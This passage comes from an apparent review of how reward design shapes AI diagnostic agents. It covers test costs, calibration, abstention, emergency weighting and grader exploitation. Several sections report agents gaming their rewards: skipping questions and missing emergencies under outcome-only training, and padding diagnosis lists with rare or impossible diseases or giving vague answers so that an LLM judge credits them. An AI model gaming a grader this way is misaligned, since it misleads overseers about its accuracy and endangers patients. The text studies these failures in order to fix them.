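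Spending less is not always better. Among models without MAI-DxO, those that spent more tended to be more accurate, and Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' lower spending as a false economy. These models considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the ones they missed. GPT-4o's work-ups cost about a third as much as o3's, but it diagnosed fewer than half of the cases correctly.

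The physicians' row is not a fair measure of what hospital care costs or achieves. The 21 physicians were generalists, who in practice could refer such patients to a specialist. They worked on only the 56 most recent cases, and the researchers barred them from using search engines because the answers are published online.

Microsoft's first announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), reported that MAI-DxO was up to 85% accurate and reached correct diagnoses more cost-effectively than physicians. The most accurate version cost $7,184 per case, more than twice the physicians' average. It cost less per correct diagnosis, about $8,400 against $14,900, but only because the physicians solved so few of these cases. The budgeted version cost less per case than the physicians.

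### What reduced the bill

MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. The second picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The fourth looks for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks test names and consistency. The panel then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

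With no budget, this arrangement cut o3's average bill by 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735, and slightly raised its accuracy. The budgeted version adds a tracker that estimates the cost of each order and the total spent so far, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the price. This roughly halved the bill, to $2,396, but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The ensemble runs several unbudgeted panels on the same case and uses another panel to choose the final answer, so its bill includes every test that any of them ordered, counting duplicates once.

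These comparisons separate the panel's effect from the budget tracker's, but they don't separate the effects of the five roles. The main evidence on the roles is the researchers' own reading of individual cases. They found that o3 alone tended to stick with its first impression and order tests that were reasonable for that impression, without comparing how much each would reduce its uncertainty for the money. The panel more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and checked whether a question to the patient could replace an expensive test.

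One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI, an EEG and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisoning inside the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, toxic-alcohol tests supported this, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795. The researchers chose this example to show the system at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often a question can replace a scan.

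### What the benchmark leaves open

None of these models was trained on SDBench's accuracy score. The benchmark results therefore show how much an accuracy score can hide, but not whether training on such a score makes agents order more tests. SIFT, a project covered in the section "Rewarding useful steps during training", does claim that outcome rewards cause indiscriminate testing.

o3 may have spent freely partly because it was following its prompt, which told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis but did not mention cost. MAI-DxO, by contrast, was explicitly encouraged to economise.

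The original 304 cases also include no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. This mix of cases limits how far the cost results apply to ordinary practice. A rare disease is far more likely in a published case that baffled doctors than in a general clinic, so its probability more often exceeds Pauker and Kassirer's lower threshold for testing. Routinely testing for rare diseases can therefore be sensible in SDBench but harmful in a general clinic.

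In October 2026 the same team published an expanded study in *Science*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *SDBench* project page says the benchmark now also includes cases from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians with access to textbooks and online references and 22% for those without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

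The new study also found savings. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports lower estimated testing costs on both sets of cases, and Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's work-ups cost less than those of human doctors. As in 2025, the savings depend on the version. The clearest figure is for a version tuned to save money, which scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. EconoTimes notes that these are benchmark estimates, not savings that any hospital has observed.

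### Do models over-test by default?

There is some evidence that existing models already choose tests sensibly without being trained to do so. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard Google model, in a commercial simulator that medical students use. The model treated simulated patients with low blood sugar, pneumonia, stroke or heart failure, and the paper compared it with an emergency physician and more than 14,000 student runs.

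The model ordered the most informative tests early. Its estimate of the diagnosis changed less and less as the case went on, and its stated confidence closely matched its accuracy. It completed cases at least as often as the students did, but talked to the patient less than the students or the physician did.

The shrinking changes in belief are weaker evidence than the order of the tests, because once a model is 95% sure of the right answer, even an excellent test can't make it much surer. An agent that picks its first tests well may also keep testing for too long. Deciding when to stop is also easier in four acute cases with common causes than in SDBench's medical puzzles.

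*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 546 emergency admissions and 12 diseases. It introduces an agent called Decision2Care, which uses a model to estimate the probability that a given test should be ordered now and orders the test if that probability is at least 0.5. In 11 of the diseases, the most common path ran from the physical examination to the test on which guidelines base the diagnosis, such as a CT scan for appendicitis. Depending on the disease, between 49% and 99% of work-ups followed that path in order. Work-ups that reach the right test can still include unnecessary ones along the way.

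Decision2Care finishes a work-up in about two seconds, which makes it practical to remove a result and see whether the diagnosis changes. When Bao and colleagues removed the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that doctors measure to detect pancreatitis, accuracy on pancreatitis cases fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests did not change accuracy. This method directly identifies tests that don't affect the diagnosis, although some may still matter for treatment, for example by revealing a complication.

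These results count against the idea that language models order tests indiscriminately unless they are trained not to. They are still consistent with o3's large bill, since the cases, prompts and models all differ, and the right test was much less obvious in o3's cases.

### Putting a price on tests

The most direct remedy is to subtract the cost of testing from the reward:

reward = value of the diagnosis − total price of the tests.

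Weighing accuracy against the cost of tests predates today's diagnostic agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to choose panels of blood tests one after another. They applied it to three narrow tasks: detecting abnormal iron stores, predicting death from sepsis and diagnosing acute kidney injury. The system matched the accuracy of leading methods while cutting testing costs by up to 85%. The researchers calculated a range of policies, each the best for a given budget, so that a hospital could choose among them.

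ED-Copilot, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, penalized tests for the time they took instead of the money they cost. It suggested laboratory tests for emergency patients and predicted critical outcomes such as death. In their benchmark, it cut the average wait from four hours to two and predicted more accurately than the systems they compared it with. Current agents have a harder task than the systems in either project because they can write almost any order in free text and have to name the disease.

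Among current projects, Murphy and Saenz apply their flat penalty to each question, and DiagAgent's reward penalizes unnecessary tests indirectly, because tests outside the reference set lower its F1 score. In the appendicitis example, with a reference set of two tests, the penalty shrinks with each unnecessary test, from 0.10 for the first to 0.07 for the second and 0.05 for the third. It is the same for an unneeded biopsy as for an unneeded blood test.

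Setting the penalty for testing requires deciding how much a correct diagnosis is worth. If it is worth V dollars and the score subtracts the bill, the budgeted MAI-DxO comes first among the agents in the SDBench table for any V below about $85,500, and the ensemble comes first above that. Neither o3 alone nor the unbudgeted panel comes first at any V. If a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1, the switch happens at a penalty of about 0.012 per $1,000 of testing. A penalty that is far too high makes guessing the better policy, as the 1,000-patient example showed.

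Training with GRPO can magnify even a small penalty for each test, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If eight attempts all reach the correct diagnosis, four with two tests and four with three, a penalty of 0.03 per test gives scores of 0.94 and 0.91. The standard deviation is 0.015, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with no penalty and four correct diagnoses out of eight has the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces using one fewer test as strongly as getting the diagnosis right, and would still do so if the penalty were 0.003.

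The same thing happens when all eight attempts are wrong. The attempts with the lowest test fees get a positive advantage, so on cases the agent can't yet solve, it learns to give up sooner. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some later variants of GRPO do, restores the intended size of the fee. Another option is to apply the fee only when the diagnosis is correct. This removes the reward for giving up early, but an agent that is going to be wrong can then order tests without any penalty.

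### What dollars leave out

The bill for the tests is itself only a proxy for the quality of the work-up. Nori and colleagues note that a practical agent would also have to consider factors such as risk, discomfort, waiting time and whether the test is available where the patient is. Prices also vary between countries, hospitals and insurers. An agent trained on one American price list could learn to avoid a scan that is cheap elsewhere, or to prefer an inexpensive procedure that is painful or dangerous.

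SDBench's largest omission for emergency patients is time. Meincke and colleagues point out that it assumes a stable patient, instant test results and no penalty for delay. In their example, a patient with bleeding between the skull and the brain needs surgery quickly, and waiting 30 minutes for an ultrasound of the heart could do serious harm, whatever the ultrasound costs. Their simulator lets the patient's condition change while the agent waits, and they report time and money separately.

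SDBench also stops counting costs at the final diagnosis. If a cheap blood test gives a false positive that later leads to a biopsy, the agent pays only for the blood test. Pauker and Kassirer's rule includes that later harm in the term f × R. To include that harm in a reward, developers would need healthy patients among the training cases, test results that are sometimes wrong, and episodes that continue long enough to show what a false positive leads to.

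## Stopping early and guessing the likely diagnosis

Agents can also test too little. Premature commitment means giving a final diagnosis before gathering findings that could change it and are worth their cost. Guessing from base rates means naming a disease because it is common, whatever the patient's findings. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, an agent that names a rare cancer after one odd blood result commits too early without following base rates, while one that orders ten tests and then names the most common disease regardless of the results is guessing from base rates after a long work-up.

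Stopping early is sometimes right. If the chance of disease is below Pauker and Kassirer's lower threshold, the test isn't worth ordering. It is also legitimate to start from a base rate, as long as the findings can still change the diagnosis. In the 1,000-patient example, a positive test leaves a 50% chance of the serious illness because only 10% of the patients had it. If half of them had it, the same result would mean a 90% chance. One way to check whether an agent is using the findings is to change a decisive one in the record and see whether the diagnosis changes too.

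### Common in the training cases

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns base rates from its training cases, which may be very different from the cases in a clinic. Zhan and colleagues, for example, trained their agent on published reports of rare diseases. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000 in a general clinic but one in 50 in a training set, and a certain rash is 20 times as likely in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. Given the rash, the chance of the disease is about 29% in the training set and 0.2% in the clinic. Naming the disease as soon as the rash appears may be a good strategy in training but a very bad one in practice. Testing the agent on more cases from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because those cases have the same base rates.

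The reward in that project discourages guessing without any work-up by scoring a wrong diagnosis made that way −0.05. But the agent can avoid this penalty with one token examination, because a wrong diagnosis then scores 0. The reward for a correct diagnosis gives a stronger incentive to investigate. If the case includes medical images, a fully correct diagnosis earns only 0.10 when the agent has obtained none of the specialist reports on them, and 1 when it has obtained them all. The reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

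### Three tasks with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks small enough for software to calculate the best policy exactly. In the diagnostic task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the agent can ask about 18 findings before choosing one of five actions, including hospital admission and emergency treatment. In the refill task, the agent decides whether a patient should continue a medication. In the dosing task, it chooses no, reduced or full treatment with a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

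The software has the frequency of each finding at each level of risk, so after any set of answers it can calculate whether another question is worth the fee of 0.03. In the diagnostic task, the best policy asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more than the best fixed action, so the questions are worth asking.

The model was MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters. It trained on 300 cases per task, and in the main tests it made 12 attempts at each of 60 other cases. The table gives the diagnostic results. A case counts as solvable if at least one of the 12 attempts earned a reward within 0.03 of the best policy's. This standard is generous because the other 11 attempts can all be poor.

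| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | High-risk cases solvable | Moderate-risk cases solvable | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 50% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only (3 runs) | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 33% ± 29 | 38% ± 18 | 1.8 |
| Credit for information (3 runs) | 0.313 ± 0.024 | 0.157 ± 0.057 | 50% ± 0 | 67% ± 10 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 100% | 63% | 4.4 |
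| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 50% | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the agent's average reward, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In one high-risk case, a patient with abdominal pain needed emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions and orders the treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. In 6 of 12 attempts, the outcome-only agent asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17.

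The fee alone doesn't explain that choice. Before fees, emergency treatment was worth 0.95 for this patient and admission 0.20, so three more questions would have reduced the reward by 0.09, while switching to emergency treatment would have added 0.75. But only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. At that difference in value, handling every emergency correctly adds about 0.025 to the average reward, which is less than the fee for asking every patient one more question. The best policy asks more only when the first answers are worrying. That takes several coordinated choices, while asking less is a single change that raises the reward immediately in most cases.

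The best policy maximizes the same reward that the outcome-only agent trained on. The reward therefore didn't favor the shortcut over a careful work-up, but training failed to reach the better policy. A developer who checked only that the reward-maximizing policy was sensible would have missed the problem.

### The other two tasks

The refill experiment began with a model that had already learned careful questioning by imitating good examples. Reinforcement learning then undid much of it.

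| Task and training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill: none | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Refill: imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refill: imitation, then outcome only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Refill: imitation, then credit for information | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |
| Dosing: none | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 |
| Dosing: outcome only | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 |
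| Dosing: credit for information, weight 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.825 | 1.2 |
| Dosing: credit for information, weight 0.1 | −0.036 | 0.556 | 2.7 |
| Dosing: credit for information, weight 0.2 | −0.091 | 0.446 | 4.1 |

In the refill task, both kinds of reinforcement learning gave the highest average rewards but left high-risk patients worse off than the untrained model did. Every refill policy that started from imitation still solved each high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, so this measure did not show the decline.

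The dosing results are harder to interpret. Outcome-only training again cut the number of questions, and the agent stopped after one question in 91% of attempts, up from 74%. Yet its reward rose overall and for the high-risk group. Murphy and Saenz still classify this as exploiting the reward, because the agent favored aggressive treatment without assessing the patient's risks. That is a judgement about procedure, and the scores in the table don't support it by themselves. However, the high-risk group consists of patients prone to clots, who benefit from strong treatment. Patients prone to bleeding are the most likely to be harmed by it, and the table has no separate figure for them.

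### Paying for information

One remedy in these experiments adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

training reward = U − c × n + λ × (total reduction in entropy).

Entropy measures uncertainty and equals zero when the condition is certain. λ sets the reward for each unit of entropy reduction. A useful question in the dosing task lowers entropy by about 0.33, so with λ at 0.1 its reward is 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. At that setting, the agent asked about as many questions as the best policy. It asked too few when λ was 0.03 and too many when λ was 0.2.

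In the diagnostic task, this credit produced the most convincing improvement in the study. Averaged over three runs, the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases that the agent could solve rose from 38% to 67%. The average reward also rose, though the ranges across runs overlap. The agent still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy, and on high-risk cases it asked an average of only 1.1 to 1.5 questions.

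The formula may be part of the reason. In the 1,000-patient example, a positive first test raises the chance of serious illness from 10% to 50%, so uncertainty goes up and the credit is −0.37. The credit for a negative test is 0.26. The average credit over all patients is positive, but patients who have the serious illness usually test positive. If a second test is also positive, the chance reaches 90% and the total credit returns to zero, so an agent can earn nothing for the questions that revealed a rare emergency. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead crediting a question for its value to the decision, such as the probability that it changes the best action.

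Their other remedy separates gathering information from acting on it. In one phase, the agent may only ask questions, and it earns reward when the answers make it possible to identify the patient's condition. In the other, it uses those answers to choose an action. The best checkpoint solved both high-risk cases, but the researchers picked it using the test cases. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared, but the agent was still asking extra questions. At the best checkpoint, it solved only 4% of the mild cases, compared with 48% before, because it kept asking questions after it should have stopped.

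Neither remedy made up for high-risk cases missing from the examples that the model had imitated. The experiment used 200 test cases, 14 of them high-risk. When 70% of the high-risk examples were missing, the starting model averaged −0.285 on high-risk cases, although at least one of its 12 attempts at each case was near-optimal. Credit for information raised the average to 0.092 but cut the share of high-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt from 100% to 14%. With separate phases, the average was 0.040 and the share was 36%. When the examples contained no high-risk cases, the model never tried emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning could not reward it for doing so.

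### How far these results reach

The main diagnostic comparison includes only two high-risk cases. The drop from 50% to 33% means that one of three training runs failed the one case the untrained model could solve. This illustrates the failure but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The evidence for the fall in the number of questions and for the results on moderate-risk cases is stronger. Most of the other experiments used one training run each.

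The patients are also synthetic, with yes-or-no findings and no conflicting or mistaken answers. The researchers set the value of each action by hand, and clinical experts did not validate these values. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in short runs may rely on shortcuts that a larger model would stop using, although a larger model might also find better shortcuts. Murphy and Saenz plan to repeat the work with a 27-billion-parameter model.

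A score for the diagnosis alone gives an agent no direct reason to ask fewer questions, so these experiments show what happens when outcome reward is combined with a small penalty for asking. There is also some evidence from a setting closer to hospital practice, where DiagAgent's work-ups got shorter under outcome reward (see "Rewarding useful steps during training").

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess

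Suppose an agent has finished its tests and three diseases remain possible, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. The honest answer is that it isn't sure and a specialist should see the patient. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 and anything else earns 0, that answer scores 0, while naming the first disease scores 0.40 on average. Even naming a disease with a 1% chance would score higher on average than "not sure".

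Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. Under such marking, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

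Their proposed repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs λ, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − λ × (1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make an agent answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the penalty should be 3, and for 90% it should be 9. In the example above, even a penalty of 1 reduces the expected score for guessing to −0.20. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds instead of being tuned to an unstated one.

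A diagnostic agent can also order another test. If tests are free, right-or-wrong marking encourages it to keep testing while its accuracy can still improve, and only then to guess. The marking scheme explains why an agent doesn't admit uncertainty at the end, but it stops early because of fees, turn limits and the difficulty of learning a long work-up. If the agent may name several diseases, it can also hedge by adding rare ones. The next section covers this tactic, which *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) discourages by giving longer lists smaller rewards.

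### Rewarding honest confidence

Another repair asks the agent to state how confident it is and scores that number too. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. They prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. With honest confidence, an answer with probability p earns p² on average, so a more probable answer always earns more.

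This reward also makes testing more valuable. In the 1,000-patient example, answering "minor" with 90% confidence earns an average reward of 0.81. After one test, the 820 patients with negative results are almost certain to have the minor illness, and the other 180 have even odds, so the average reward rises to about 0.845. The first test adds nothing to an accuracy score, but it adds about 0.035 to this reward, slightly more than Murphy and Saenz deduct per question.

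A common alternative is the logarithmic score, which, for a stated confidence q, adds log q when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. Combined with a point for correctness, it can reward a deliberate mistake. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. The deliberate mistake scores higher on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

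Damani and colleagues tested their reward on general questions and mathematics, not on medicine. On the type of question used in training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with their reward, compared with 0.37 under ordinary right-or-wrong training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On unfamiliar types of question, the gap was still 0.21, compared with 0.46 under ordinary training. A diagnostic agent could face a similar shift to unfamiliar cases when it moves from one hospital's patients to another's.

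*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to diagnosis. Its system, LA-CDM, uses one language model in two roles. The first proposes a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 10, and the second uses both to decide whether to order a test or stop. Training alternates between imitating the correct diagnosis, scoring the confidence, and rewarding correct final diagnoses minus the cost of tests.

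The data came from the hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Training raised average accuracy across the four diseases from 64.5% to 81.3% and cut the average cost of tests from $1,522 to $1,296. The calibration gap fell from 0.069 to 0.037. Yu and colleagues' blood-test system, described in the previous section, identified 74% of cases of appendicitis, the most common disease in the set, but no cases of cholecystitis. It couldn't read imaging reports, so missing information may explain this result just as well as base-rate guessing does.

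It's unclear how much of LA-CDM's improvement came from calibration. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues removed the first role, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.5% in a version without test costs, but this also removed the training in proposing diagnoses. LA-CDM uses the logarithmic score, which on its own rewards a wrong diagnosis given with 0% confidence as much as a right one given with 100%. The imitation phase counters this incentive, and the proposed diagnoses became more accurate during training, so there is no sign that the model exploited it. Every patient had one of the four diseases, so the results can't show whether the agent would admit uncertainty about a fifth.

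Training a model to state its confidence can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model's stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. Its written explanations often expressed high confidence, so it was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when a model trains for accuracy and calibration together, the updates that improve one conflict with those that improve the other. For agents that use tools, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that stated confidence can collapse when the rewards for right and wrong answers overlap. Damani and colleagues' formula has such an overlap, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence.

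An agent's confidence in its leading diagnosis isn't enough to decide what to do, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the agent is 90% sure that a patient has a minor illness, the right action depends on whether the remaining 10% is the chance of another minor illness or of a heart attack.

### Credit for abstaining or referring

Telling a model about the penalty for mistakes has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, science and medicine, let them abstain, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. *CLEAR* (2026) found that models answering medical questions chose "I don't know" less often than if they had picked at random.

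Training with a penalty for wrong answers changes behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on multiple-choice medical questions, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers, as share of all questions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
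| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 21.1% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |

At a penalty of 5, wrong answers almost disappeared, but the model answered only 6% of all questions correctly, down from 50%. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of questions. That is reasonable for a weak model that is rarely 91% sure of an answer, but it would be little help in a clinic. Abstentions were more common on difficult questions. The model trained without a penalty correctly answered 37.6% of the questions that the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined, compared with 50.1% of all questions.

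These questions came with all the information the model would get. A diagnostic agent could order a test instead of abstaining, and the scoring rule favors testing whenever affordable tests would make the agent confident enough to answer. But referring every patient immediately takes one step, like guessing, so the agent may learn to do that before it learns to order tests. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training before it recovered. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

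The credit for referral therefore has to be set carefully. *TIAR* (2026) points out that giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however difficult the questions are. It proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining during training. Zhan and colleagues give their agent 0.15 for deferring to a human on a case beyond its knowledge, rising to 0.45 during training, and −0.05 for deferring on other diagnostic cases. They count a case as beyond its knowledge if two general-purpose models failed on it in every trial. This teaches the agent to recognize cases that such models can't solve, but not necessarily patients for whom a mistake would be dangerous.

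### Heavier penalties for dangerous misses

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, shouldn't mean choosing the most likely diagnosis, because one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. The patient also may not have mentioned the decisive symptom. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that an unlikely disease can still pose a high risk. It cites a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies.

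The obvious repair is to penalize a dangerous miss more than a false alarm. *CRS-Triage* (2026) did this for a system that sorts emergency patients. As the penalty for underestimating urgency grew, the system made that error less often, but it overestimated urgency more often and became slightly less accurate overall. The researchers settled on a ratio of three to one as a practical compromise. They based that ratio on the trade-off in their two datasets, and it does not measure how much worse a miss is for patients.

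Adding a small weight for catching emergencies may not change which policy scores highest. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) scores triage programs by 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × the share of emergencies caught. If the serious illness in the 1,000-patient example counts as the emergency, this formula gives 0.765 for always answering "minor", 0.900 for testing once and 0.948 for retesting positives. It penalizes the blind guess but still ranks retesting positives above a single test, even though retesting does more harm. The weight on emergencies would have to exceed 0.44 to reverse that order.

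Weights above about 0.89 create the opposite shortcut, where an agent scores better by calling every patient seriously ill than by testing once. The triage project guards against this by rejecting any program with less than 50% accuracy. This rules out always answering "emergency" unless at least half the cases are emergencies.

Training can also cancel the weighting. If some attempts at an emergency case catch the emergency and the rest miss it, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same whether a miss loses 1 point or 20. The larger penalty still matters relative to other parts of the reward, such as question fees, but it doesn't make that case count more than a mild one. Developers can drop the division or include more emergencies in training, though adding emergencies distorts the base rates the agent learns.

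### Reporting results by risk group

Reporting results for dangerous cases separately doesn't change what an agent learns, but it can stop a developer from choosing the wrong version. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage benchmark based on Nigerian primary care, criticizes standard medical benchmarks for reporting a single accuracy figure that doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a lower overall score than the leading models but the lowest rate of underestimated urgency, at 5.3%. A clinic that mainly wanted to avoid missed emergencies might reasonably prefer it.

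The same approach reveals a drop in LA-CDM's accuracy on one disease that barely shows in the average. Adding test costs to its reward saved about $132 per patient and lowered one overall measure of accuracy from 84.3% to 84.1%. Accuracy on diverticulitis fell from 82.1% to 75.0%, while accuracy on two of the other diseases rose slightly.

Such figures are imprecise when groups are small. Even if an agent catches every emergency in a test set, the set must include about 60 emergencies to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. If emergencies were as rare as in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test, finding 60 would take about 1,800 randomly drawn cases. It is easier to collect 60 emergencies deliberately, report them separately, and use the natural mix of patients to measure false alarms and unnecessary tests.

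## Exploiting the grader and the simulated patient

When an agent over-tests or guesses from base rates, a physician re-marking its diagnoses could give the same score, but that score doesn't reflect how the agent reached them. In other cases the score itself is wrong, because the judge accepts diagnoses that a physician would reject or the simulated patient reveals information that a real one couldn't. Charging for tests or giving more weight to emergencies doesn't fix these errors, because the judge still decides which diagnoses are correct and the simulator still supplies the findings.

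### Padded and vague diagnoses

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, from July 2026, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that works on pathology cases, where the main evidence is tissue under a microscope. The model first lists up to ten possible diagnoses and the tests that would tell them apart. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis. In training, a larger language model judged the model's answers by looking for the reference diagnosis among them.

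Models added rare diseases to their lists in every case, which raised their score whenever one happened to be correct. Some of these diseases were impossible for the patient, such as one that occurs only in the opposite sex. The judge could be right that a list contained the reference diagnosis, but the list should not have been rewarded as if it were a diagnosis. Models also gave diagnoses so broad that the judge wrongly accepted them as matches for many different reference diagnoses.

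The researchers changed the judge's instructions in two ways. The first was to add a check for contradictions. The judge records a failure, and the reward drops by 0.3, if the list includes a disease that doesn't exist or one that clearly conflicts with the reference, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer.

With the second change, the judge applies the same penalty to a diagnosis so vague that it also fits the diseases the original case report considered and rejected. For example, if the reference is Kaposi sarcoma, a tumor of the blood vessels, and the report rejected angiosarcoma and hemangioma, "vascular tumor" is penalized because it fits all three.

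The first check misses rare diseases that are merely implausible for the patient, because they don't contradict the reference. The second needs a recorded list of alternatives, which only 384 of the 959 training cases have.

The study doesn't measure the effect of either check, because no training run leaves one out. It does test a third measure, which gives less credit when the right diagnosis is lower in the list or the list is longer. If the right diagnosis is in place i of a list of n,

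reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)),

where a smaller τ concentrates the credit on the first place. The researchers set τ to 0.8 for the first list and 1.5 once test results are in. Compared with a flat reward of 1 for any match, this shortened the average first list from 9.56 diagnoses to 7.39. The share of first lists containing the right diagnosis rose slightly, from 62.4% to 64.8%, and accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. The dropped diagnoses had therefore added little.

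The lists probably stayed long because the formula barely penalizes later entries. With τ at 0.8, a correct first diagnosis scores 1 by itself, 0.78 with one other disease after it, 0.73 with two and 0.71 with nine. Extending the list from three entries to ten therefore lowers the score by only 0.02.

In one of the study's examples, the model still used the shortcuts after training. For a patient with Kaposi sarcoma, it listed ten diagnoses, all of them wrong. Eight began with "metastatic". One of these was the catch-all "metastatic tumor", and another was "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and don't spread.

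Other projects mark down answers that list extra diseases. The judge that Nori and colleagues use for SDBench gives 3 out of 5, below the pass mark, when an answer adds an unrelated disease to the correct one. Zhan and colleagues use a stricter rule in training. For a case with one reference disease, an answer that names it exactly scores 1 / (0.3n + 0.7), where n is the number of diseases named, and any score below 0.85 is reduced to zero. Naming one extra disease gives 0.77, so the agent gets no credit. Their headline accuracy figure ignores extra diseases, so it can overstate the performance of models that list several, but they also report precision, which does count them.

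Strict rules of this kind also discourage honest answers. An agent that can't decide between two diseases gets no credit for naming both, even when a doctor would want to know about both. Asking for a list first and a single diagnosis later partly avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't raise its score by padding the list.

### Partial credit for similar answers

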